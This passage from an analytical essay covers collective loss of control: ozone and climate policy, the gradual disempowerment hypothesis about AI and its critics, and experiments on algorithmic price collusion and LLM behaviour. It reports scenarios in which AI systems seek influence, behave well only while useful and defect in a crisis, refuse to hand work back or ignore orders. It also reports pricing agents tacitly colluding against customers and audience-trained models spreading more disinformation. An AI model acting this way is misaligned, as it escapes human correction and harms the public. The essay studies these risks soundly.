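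Because of this lag, the state of the ozone layer in any one year is a poor measure of control. The 2025 hole was unusually small, but The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, mainly because of an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica. The treaty had not failed in between. One scientist estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the harmful gases had still been at their 2000 peak.

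Control is easier to see in how governments respond when something goes wrong. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed the Kigali Amendment, which extended the treaty to cover HFCs. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although no country admitted to making it. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within about two years emissions had fallen sharply.

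Some faults remain uncorrected. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that industrial emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes a gap between countries' reported emissions of the gas HFC-23 and the amounts scientists infer from the air. It also gives a campaign group's estimate that poorer countries will need at least $1.23 billion from the fund for 2027 to 2029. According to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026), governments settled on $695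 million, 28 per cent less than the $965 million for the previous three years.

Nobody had collective control of the ozone layer before 1987, so governments gained it for the first time, although people often describe them as regaining it. They could still lose it if they stopped paying into the fund or measuring the air. A harmful process can therefore run for decades with nobody in charge and still come under control. The case does not show that this is common, since there were few producers and they had substitutes to sell.

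Climate change is a harder case, because almost everyone burns fossil fuels or buys things from people who do. Governments have a procedure, the Paris Agreement, but each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. According to United Nations figures reported in the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), emissions would have to fall by 18 per cent between 2025 and 2030 to keep warming as low as is still possible. Current pledges, if fully met, would cut them by only 5 to 8 per cent. If present policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100.

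According to the UN report, the opportunity to hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot "has been lost". That is a lost option, which is different from lost control. A driver who misses her exit can no longer arrive on time, but she still controls the car. Governments have joint ability over the climate and some weak collective control, and they have never had much more control than that. It is more accurate to say that they have so far failed to gain control than that they have lost it.

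### Criteria for lost control

These cases suggest four conditions for saying that a group has lost control of an outcome:

1. At some earlier time, the group had more control over that same outcome, by the same standard.
2. The outcome now responds less when members of the group change their minds, or they can no longer carry out what they decide.
3. They did not hand the decision to someone else on terms that let them take it back.
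4. Their usual means of correction, such as elections, courts or treaties, would fail if they tried them.

An ordinary social problem fails to meet at least one of these conditions. The shortage of flats in Sandy's city fails the first unless the city once had a working remedy. A parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates fails the third, as long as parliament can repeal the law. The town with the low reservoir fails the fourth because it has an election coming. None of the conditions depends on how bad the outcome is, so a group can lose control of something that happens to go well, and most terrible problems are not cases of lost control.

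The fourth condition is the hardest to establish. If people have not tried to correct an outcome, we have to estimate what would happen if they did, and those who profit from the outcome have a reason to say that an attempt would fail. A failed attempt is better evidence, if it was serious.

Once we specify the group and the outcome, we can usually say fairly definitely whether the group had any control to begin with. How much control it has lost, how long the loss will last and how hard it would be to regain control are matters of degree. Americans who changed their minds about Prohibition needed three-quarters of the states to repeal it, and they succeeded in December 1933, almost fourteen years after it took effect. They were slow, but they had not lost control of their liquor laws. If the Constitution had required all 48 states to agree, South Carolina, which voted against repeal, could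 have kept Prohibition in force nationwide.

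## Gradual disempowerment by AI and the charge of determinism

Americans ended Prohibition partly because voters had changed their minds and partly because governments that were short of money in the Depression wanted to tax alcohol again. According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, AI could weaken both people's formal powers, such as the vote, and the need that states and firms have for them, until the loss of influence is permanent. Critics reply that this account leaves out the people who would fight back, and that it is a new form of technological determinism.

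### Harm without a culprit

The hypothesis grew out of earlier attempts to explain how AI could do harm even if nobody misused it and nothing malfunctioned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, complained that analysts had sorted the dangers into misuse and accidents, which draws attention to the last person or machine in a causal chain. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology. They argued that in many situations the danger would stay about the same if any one person behaved differently, just as it may be more useful after an avalanche to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

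One of their examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car detected the woman in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake, fearing that an oversensitive one might make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

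The example is less clear-cut than the avalanche, because particular engineers switched off the brake and their managers could have forbidden it. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that the word "structural" suggests no specific person or organization was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. But whatever we call the risk, we can ask what would happen if one person acted differently. We can then tell whether individual control is enough or people would have to act jointly, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought many risks from AI require joint action.

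In *What failure looks like*, also from 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how such a process might unfold. Machine learning is good at finding, by trial and error, whatever raises a measurable score. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it, and an AI system trained only to lower the figure would not favour the honest method. In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice such tricks and improve the measures. He expected this work eventually to become too complex for people, who would automate it too and "ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory".

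He expected them to resist. He predicted populist but badly aimed campaigns for reform, and thought some states would "really put on the brakes" and then fall behind economically and militarily. Most people might never agree that things had gone wrong, since many of them would be getting richer.

In the second half of the essay, some AI systems come to seek influence for themselves, behave well while that is useful to them, and stop during a crisis. Christiano presented both halves as an account of what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people intend. One commenter thought the essay led readers to overlook the use of force. If machines also controlled every effective army, the commenter argued, humanity could not fight back even if it were united. People who only lack organization still have the joint ability to resist, but in this scenario they would lose that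 too.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared future AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated the world's work. He thought people would eventually be unable to take the work back, because they would have no other way to get it done and because nearly everyone "doing anything in the world" would by then be an AI system that did not want them to have it back.

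Another AI researcher, Andrew Critch, tried to describe the process in a way that didn't depend on any particular machine or firm. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to play out whichever people or machines carry out its steps. For example, when a group of friends walks to a restaurant, different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

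Critch then tells a story about what he calls the production web. Companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and need nothing from people. They sell people cheap goods for a time, but eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Two other versions end the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In the other, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and the others relax their rules or become insignificant.

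Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than the behavior of particular firms. He thought the most likely route to disaster was a market failure that might need new antitrust enforcement, which suggests that governments could intervene.

The three versions illustrate the idea vividly, but they are not evidence that a real process is robust, because Critch wrote all three endings. A reader might also ask why the companies' shareholders would put up with this, since a fully automated firm could still spend its profits as its human owners wished. The combined effect of the owners' separate orders might harm them all, as with the ten firms and their safety checks, but owners who were still rich and in charge would have good reason to agree on a rule. The story therefore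 works only if the owners cannot agree in time or the machines do not quite do what their owners want. Critch relies partly on the machines not doing so, since the companies' real objectives are opaque products of their training.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, gives a different account of gradual risk. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system overwhelms humanity in a single event, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, harms that researchers usually class as ethical or social, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse.

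*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. Chin cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. Trading algorithms that firms had spent years adopting helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American share prices, which recovered within half an hour. Chin grants that nobody lost any autonomy that day. The crash resembles the slow weakening and sudden break that Kasirzadeh describes more than it resembles gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a crash.

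### The six claims

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) is the fullest statement of the hypothesis. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improved steadily and each system did what its users asked. It makes six claims.

1. People act on large social systems, such as economies and governments, which in turn shape people's future. These systems are now "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that they broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
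2. People keep the systems aligned explicitly, by actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems rely on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
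5. The systems affect one another, so a failure of alignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If the failures grow together, people would probably become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and might eventually be unable even to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Giddens's *The Constitution of Society* only for the idea that people make the systems that shape them. They add their own judgement that these systems are fairly well aligned. They acknowledge that markets have traded in human beings and that ideologies have led people to commit genocide. But they argue that even brutal systems have depended on people to run them, which left people some influence and limited how much harm the systems could do before they collapsed.

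The argument depends most on implicit influence. A state that needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers has a reason to school them, keep them healthy and listen to them to some extent, whatever its constitution says. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced responsive institutions to rulers' need for money and armies. People in the security forces can also refuse orders. In August 1991 an elite unit in Moscow declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A government whose weapons needed no crews would not face the risk of such a refusal.

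No one has yet seen a state that needs no people, so the best evidence comes from states that need them less. Political scientists call a government that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue a "rentier state". Such governments tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their government needs them much more than it would in the scenario.

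The second claim also overstates how much people's influence depends on being needed. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, who had almost no say in how they lived. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many countries court them because they vote. Pensioners may be safe partly because their states need their children and grandchildren, and nobody knows how long their votes would protect them if the state needed no workers at all. These cases suggest that being needed gives people some protection but doesn't by itself determine their influence.

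### From wages to policy

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy because most people can buy things only if they can sell their work. Farmers, drivers and baristas all work to bring a customer a cup of coffee, and she can pay for it because someone pays for her work too. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP.

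Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. If workers spend nine-tenths of their income and owners two-fifths, consumers spend 54 + 16 = 70. Now suppose AI takes over most jobs, and workers receive only 10 of the same 100 while owners receive 90. Consumers spend 9 + 36 = 45, and the remaining 55 goes into investment, perhaps in more data centres. The workers' share of consumer spending has fallen from 77 per cent to 20 per cent, so firms have much less reason to care what workers want to buy.

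Workers might still be better off. If AI raised output tenfold, their 10 per cent share would be worth 100, up from 60. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say in economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The government's interests change with the source of its income. If output stays at 100 and the government takes 30 per cent of everybody's income, it collects 30 both before and after automation, but the amount workers pay falls from 18 to 3. The government then loses much of its financial reason to educate them, and ignoring them would cost it less.

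The state could tax the owners more and pay everyone an income, which would restore workers' spending. Kulveit and colleagues think this would shift the problem from the economy to the state. People would rely on the state for income at a time when it needed them less, and it could threaten to stop paying.

*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that firms will automate under the kind of competition Dafoe described, because firms that insist on close human oversight would be slower and more expensive. Students and employers would also stop investing in skills that AI may soon supply, which would make people more likely to be replaced. Firms that profit from automation could then spend some of that money to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades without AI.

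This chain depends on AI replacing nearly all human work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI may be able to do the new tasks as well. But even if they are right about most jobs, workers in the few that remain could still have considerable power, because their ability to stop production depends more on whether anyone can do without them than on their share of income. Air traffic controllers, for example, earn a tiny share of national income but can ground every airliner in a country by stopping work.

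### Which kind of control people would lose

Kulveit and colleagues claim that people have partial influence over history and could lose most of that influence. They do not say that humanity ever planned its history, so the objection that people were never in control does little to weaken their argument.

Of the five standards, tracking would be the first to fail. "Alignment", as the paper defines it, differs slightly from tracking, because a system could satisfy people's wishes without responding to them. Under relative disempowerment, people might have everything they wanted in 2040 and discover only when they changed their minds in 2050 that the system did not change in response. They would be like citizens under Pettit's kindly committee. The sixth claim is about influence, so it would be true of them however comfortable they were.

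Collective control would be lost next. Politicians would still win elections, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing law was. Oversight boards could not follow the answers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction". In their most extreme scenarios, people would lose joint ability too, because even a united population could not take back the economy or the police. Individual control would mostly last until then. A voter could still choose a candidate, and a manager could still choose between two AI suppliers.

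Evidence that people are losing one of these is not evidence that they have lost the others. If researchers found that policy now follows public opinion less closely, they would have some evidence of weaker tracking. They would still need to show that voters can no longer correct this, and they would need much more evidence to show that nobody can.

People keep control over work they hand to AI if they can take it back, but one organization may be able to do this when all of them together cannot. A hospital that hands its X-rays to AI can cancel the contract and hire radiologists from elsewhere. If every hospital in the country tried this in the same year, after a decade in which nobody had trained as a radiologist, most would find nobody to hire. Each hospital would be in the position of a prisoner in Cohen's room, who can leave only if the others stay.

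### If nobody needs the subordinates

Giddens's dialectic of control is the idea that subordinates have some influence over their superiors because the superiors depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues do not mention this idea, so what follows is an inference from Giddens's theory, although its conclusion is close to their second and third claims.

Factory workers can put pressure on a manager by slowing down only if the factory needs them. If machines do their work, they lose that resource, and Giddens's theory gives no reason to expect that they will gain another. Their influence does not necessarily pass to the manager, however, because she still depends on whoever does the work. If a ministry replaces the only clerk who knows where the files are with an AI system, the system's supplier gains the clerk's advantage. If the system has aims of its own, it may gain that advantage itself. A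 ruler who automates to stop depending on the people may therefore end up depending on something harder to bargain with. Christiano, for example, imagined military leaders whose automated forces ignore an order.

People would also keep some resources that do not come from their work. They might own land that a data centre needs, or be able to block the road to it. Rival leaders might want their support against each other. So the theory implies that people would have less influence if nobody needed their labour, but not that they would have none.

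### Jedlička's critique

The most detailed sociological critique of the hypothesis came from the Czech Academy of Sciences in August 2026. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) credits Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. with bringing economics, politics and culture into the study of AI risk, but thinks they use the social sciences superficially and remain determinists. By determinism he partly means building scenarios that start from technical momentum and work out its effects on a society that hardly reacts.

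His main complaint is that all the feedback in these scenarios is positive, meaning that each change increases the danger. He says they leave out negative feedback, which would slow the growth of that danger. For instance, job losses might lead voters to elect a party that restricts automation, which would reduce further job losses. Without such feedback, he writes, society in these scenarios slides "towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". He attributes the omission to the use of systems theory, which sociologists have long criticized for neglecting agency and conflict.

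Jedlička gives examples of such opposition. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to poison companies' training data. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly for rules on the use of AI. He points out that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organizing than earlier ones. He can imagine a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing a bloc of "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their autonomy.

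He also argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology. A sound bank can fail if enough customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, if a company lays off staff because of bad management but the public blames AI, the public's anger may still change the law.

Another objection is to the fairly uniform adoption of AI that Kulveit and colleagues expect to end in "global and permanent" disempowerment. Jedlička expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter rules and more social protection than the United States, while China's Communist Party tightly controls companies and what people say about AI. A single decision can also fix a technology's course for a long time, as when an Act of 1846 settled Britain's "gauge war" over the width of railway track.

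People's feelings about AI may divide them further. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded strongly within days with robots that could not speak. People who grow up attached to machines may defend them. Others may resist AI because they feel it threatens a freedom they value, a response psychologists call reactance.

He derives the idea in his title, the social singularity, from this argument. A technological singularity is a supposed threshold beyond which AI improves explosively. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society that people cause because they expect the technological one. They might act years before any machine reached the threshold, and might prevent any from reaching it.

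### Resistance and its timing

The complaint about feedback goes too far, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss at length the possibility that states, markets and culture could correct one another. They also describe negative feedback that works now. Beliefs that ruin a community tend to disappear with it, and societies slowly develop "antibodies" to hazards such as spam. They argue, perhaps wrongly, that AI would weaken these corrections or turn them against people.

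The complaint about conflict is about half right. Kulveit and colleagues raise the objection that people would notice and organize. They answer that pressure in one part of society spreads to the rest, so that companies would use their new wealth to fight restrictions, and that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. Jedlička knows the argument about the security forces and considers it peripheral. That argument does leave a gap, because it applies to a state that has already automated its police and army, and much less to the years before that, when the soldiers, programmers and electricians would still be human.

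Those years matter because, in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages grow while AI takes over tasks and then collapse before it has taken over the last of them. The model is inspired by the work of the economists Korinek and Suh. If people wait for their pay to fall before they resist, they will already be losing their bargaining power. Acting on a forecast, as Jedlička's social singularity supposes, would let them resist when they are strongest, but organizers would have to recruit people whose wages are rising.

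Much therefore depends on whether people will fight a loss they only expect. The machine-breakers of 1811 were already suffering. The Hollywood writers are better evidence for Jedlička because most of the harm they were fighting had not yet happened, but about 11,500 writers with a strong union are easier to organize than a whole population.

Conflict can also fail to change an outcome. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising may strengthen the order it tried to overthrow. Two large blocs fighting over AI may both lose control of it. To show that people would keep control, Jedlička would need to explain how resistance becomes a decision that somebody can carry out and later correct.

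Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about differences between countries' institutions. But they consider countries that hold back, and worry that the most powerful economies would then be the ones whose people had the least influence. Christiano and Critch made similar predictions. If these predictions are right, a country that holds back only delays its people's loss of influence. Jedlička doesn't explain why the European Union could hold out, but nobody has shown that it couldn't. That depends on how large an advantage automation gives its rivals and whether they threaten it. As with Japan before Perry, a useful forecast would have to estimate how long a country in a given position could hold out.

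Jedlička discusses beliefs and anticipation, which *Gradual Disempowerment* largely leaves out. Yet Kulveit and colleagues are themselves trying to change the future by predicting it. They think intervention is still possible, and propose measuring AI's share of GDP, taxing its revenues, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan, and they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. If enough people believed the warning and found something better, the forecast would turn out to be false. Merton argued that this happened to Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer.

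Whether the hypothesis is determinist depends on the version of determinism. Strong determinists hold that people have no real alternative. Kulveit and colleagues deny this, though they sometimes sound as if they believe it, as when they claim that those who resist the pressure to automate "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". The mild version, that technology pushes society hard in one direction, fits their view better. But most of the push comes from competition between firms and states, and people can sometimes change the terms of that competition.

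### Whether it would happen, and whether it would be lost control

Most of these objections concern how likely the scenario is. Workers may resist in time, countries may diverge, AI may leave some essential jobs to people, and owners may keep their machines obedient and agree on rules. These possibilities make disempowerment less likely or less complete, but they don't show that people would still be in control if the scenario happened. Almost all of Jedlička's critique is of this kind. He gives no odds, and he allows that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. He even grants that people could lose control permanently while living peacefully beside AI.

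Other objections would apply even if the scenario were certain. One is that people cannot have lost control if they chose every step, since managers would have bought the software and voters would have elected the ministers who installed it. But a person can agree to each step without agreeing to the combined result, and usually nobody would have asked people about that result. If a later vote to undo the steps would have no effect, voters would have lost control despite their original consent.

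It also matters whose control is lost, because the remedies differ. Suppose a few hundred shareholders and officials still directed the machines, and everyone else lived on what this group chose to pay them. Most people would have lost control, but humanity would not have lost it to AI. Kulveit and colleagues discuss both possibilities. Breaking up companies or taxing fortunes could help against a small ruling group, but would do little if the owners could no longer direct the machines either.

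The reply that people build and buy these systems does not settle either question. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people do, and they think "individuals and institutions following their local incentives" would be enough to bring about the result. Constructivists can add that designers could make AI systems easier to do without, which could make the outcome less likely.

Whether an attempt at correction would fail is the hardest thing to establish in advance. Organizations could learn something about this by practising working without AI. A tax office that did so for one week a year would find out whether its staff could still do the work, though one office's success would not show that every office could manage at once.

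## Experiments on collective effects of interacting algorithms

Economists and computer scientists have tested, on a small scale, one assumption of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, that programs with ordinary goals can together produce a result nobody specified. Nobody can test the full hypothesis in a laboratory, because it is about whole societies over decades. Many of the experiments have involved prices, because economic theory predicts what competing firms should charge and researchers can measure how far the programs' prices differ from that prediction.

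### Programs that learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which pairs of simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program acted for one of two firms, whose products were similar and cost 1 to make. In every period, both programs simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, and simulated customers bought one of the products or nothing. The competitive price, at which neither firm can earn more that period by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

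The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each kept a table of scores, one for every price it could charge after every pair of prices in the previous period, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores. At first a program picked prices at random, but over time it increasingly picked the price with the highest score. After each period it updated the score of the price it had just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this period + δ × best score available next period)

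Here α is the weight of new experience and δ is the weight of the future. The main experiment used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. If the old score is 6, the profit is 0.3, and the best score available next is 6.2, the new score is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6.2), or about 6.03. The rule included nothing about cooperation or retaliation, and the two programs could not communicate.

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues calculated a profit gain:

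profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 per cent under full competition and 100 per cent under perfect collusion. The experiments covered 10,000 combinations of learning settings, with 1,000 runs of each, and the average gain was always between 70 and 90 per cent. In the combination studied most closely, it was 85 per cent. A firm in this market earns about 0.22 per period at the competitive price and 0.34 under monopoly, so a gain of 85 per cent means a profit of about 0.32.

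High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting pays. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and in most cases both were back at their old prices after five to seven periods. From a price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, and the forced cut cost the first firm 3 to 4 per cent of its long-run profit. More than 95 per cent of such cuts were unprofitable. After a small cut, both programs set prices below that cut before returning to the old price, which is hard to explain as a mere drift back. When the programs had no memory and so could not retaliate, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

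Similar retaliation could keep the ten firms on their manual safety checks, but here the firms' customers pay for it.

The main weakness of the experiment is its time scale. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at five minutes a period, though profits began to rise much earlier. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, but the new pairs recovered most of it in less than a tenth of the original time.

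### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for a similar effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but the stations did not announce when they started using it. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain how they and their colleagues identified adopters from sudden changes in four habits: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to changes in the oil price and in the local weather. If at least two of these habits changed within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

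A station might adopt the software just when its margins were about to rise anyway. To account for this, the team used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign that head office was encouraging adoption for reasons unrelated to any one station's prospects.

They estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent. A station that made 8 cents a litre would make about 9.2, so drivers would pay roughly a cent more. The increase appeared only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did. Once all the stations in a market had adopted, they were more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise.

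If these estimates are right, a single station that kept its old methods was enough to hold down margins in its market. One of the ten firms with safety checks could achieve much less by refusing to automate.

The size of the increase in margins is uncertain. An earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors estimated it at 9 per cent for stations with competitors, and 28 per cent for two-station markets in which both stations adopted the software. The team never saw the software itself. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted the product of one company, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations bought the same product, its design might explain the higher margins better than separate programs learning to retaliate. Clark and Ershov could not tell which stations shared software, and they knew of no direct evidence that any of the firms had acted anticompetitively.

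To strengthen competition, German law requires fuel stations to report their prices so that drivers can compare them. Pricing software can use the same data to watch every rival continuously, so the law may have helped to make the market less competitive.

### Language models that set prices

Q-learning takes so long to train that it was easy to doubt the 2020 result mattered in practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; latest version August 2026) repeated the experiment with language models, which need no such training. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two firms in the same kind of market for 300 periods. In each period, each copy received recent prices, its firm's sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous period. Its instructions, written in everyday language, were to maximize long-run profit. They did not suggest cooperating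 or mention that the rival was also a computer.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions 21 times each. The first ended by repeating that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Models given the first version also answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more, so the difference was one of emphasis.

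The models' notes suggest that avoiding price wars was one reason for the high prices. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. Fish and colleagues then went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price was on average 0.039 higher, about 5 per cent of a monopolist's mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The replacement also erased the model's other notes, but this can hardly explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

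In February 2026 they tried GPT-5.2 with the first version of the instructions, and the average price was 1.79, still well above 1.47. The table compares profit gains across the experiments. The language-model figures are calculated from the average profits that Fish and colleagues report.

| Programs and market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, two firms | 85% |
| Q-learning, three firms | 64% |
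| Q-learning, four firms | 56% |
| Q-learning, two firms, little weight on the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |
| GPT-4, instructions that mention undercutting | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, instructions that stress profit | 43% |

These differences support the constructivists, because nothing in the technology fixes the price at 1.79. The outcome depends on how many firms compete, which learning rule a programmer picks and how a shopkeeper words a request. Fish and colleagues also cite research on how an online marketplace could be designed to limit the harm. The marketplace might, for instance, show the cheapest seller first.

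But the people who make these choices may not know their effects. Economic theory predicts that firms collude less when they give less weight to the future, so Fish and colleagues added an instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and references to price wars became more common in the models' notes. The researchers also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, and it answered no. A seller could ask the same question, be reassured, and still end up overcharging customers.

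Both experiments had only a few firms and a simple market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), by other researchers, reports related behaviour in a different setting. Models that chose how much of several goods to sell divided the market between themselves.

### A convention without a vote

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied a choice among equally good options. The population was usually 24 agents, all running the same language model. At each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

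With three of the four models, the whole population settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

Some of the ten letters won far more often than others, although all should have won equally often. For two of the models, agents with no memory of earlier meetings had shown no detectable preference among the letters. The imbalance arose from how agents responded to experience. In a version with only the letters M and Q, an agent that had failed to match twice, in a particular order, then chose M with probability 0.85. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q with probability only 0.45. Over many meetings, such differences tipped the whole population towards one letter.

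Testing the agents one at a time, before they had interacted with any others, would not have revealed this. It is a small, clean example of Misa's argument about scale, because the researchers could observe both the individual agents and the group.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the losing letter. Once there were enough of them, all the other agents switched to it, much as in a threshold model. Overturning a favoured letter took more of these agents. So a minority of agents that never switch, whether run by a regulator or a fraudster, can change a group's convention even when its ordinary members can't easily do so.

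The agents chose among meaningless letters and earned points for agreeing. All agents in a population used the same model, so any quirk in how it responded to experience affected them all. A population with several models might favour different letters or none. Individual preferences also sometimes determined the outcome. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, because the agents preferred A from the start.

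### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in a simulated competition much like the wind tunnel in Dafoe's account of vicarious selection. The paper's title refers to an online essay that uses Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, as a symbol of destructive competition. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

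El and Zou had a model write two messages about the same item, and a simulated audience of 20 people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. They then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the test messages for false or harmful content.

Trained models usually beat their untrained versions, but in 18 of 20 comparisons a larger share of their messages had some harmful feature. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts while the trained model won about 57.5 per cent of contests. El and Zou report that such behaviour appeared even when models were instructed to stay truthful.

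Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.78 per cent to 6.64 per cent under one method and 5.53 per cent under the other, although the model won more often.

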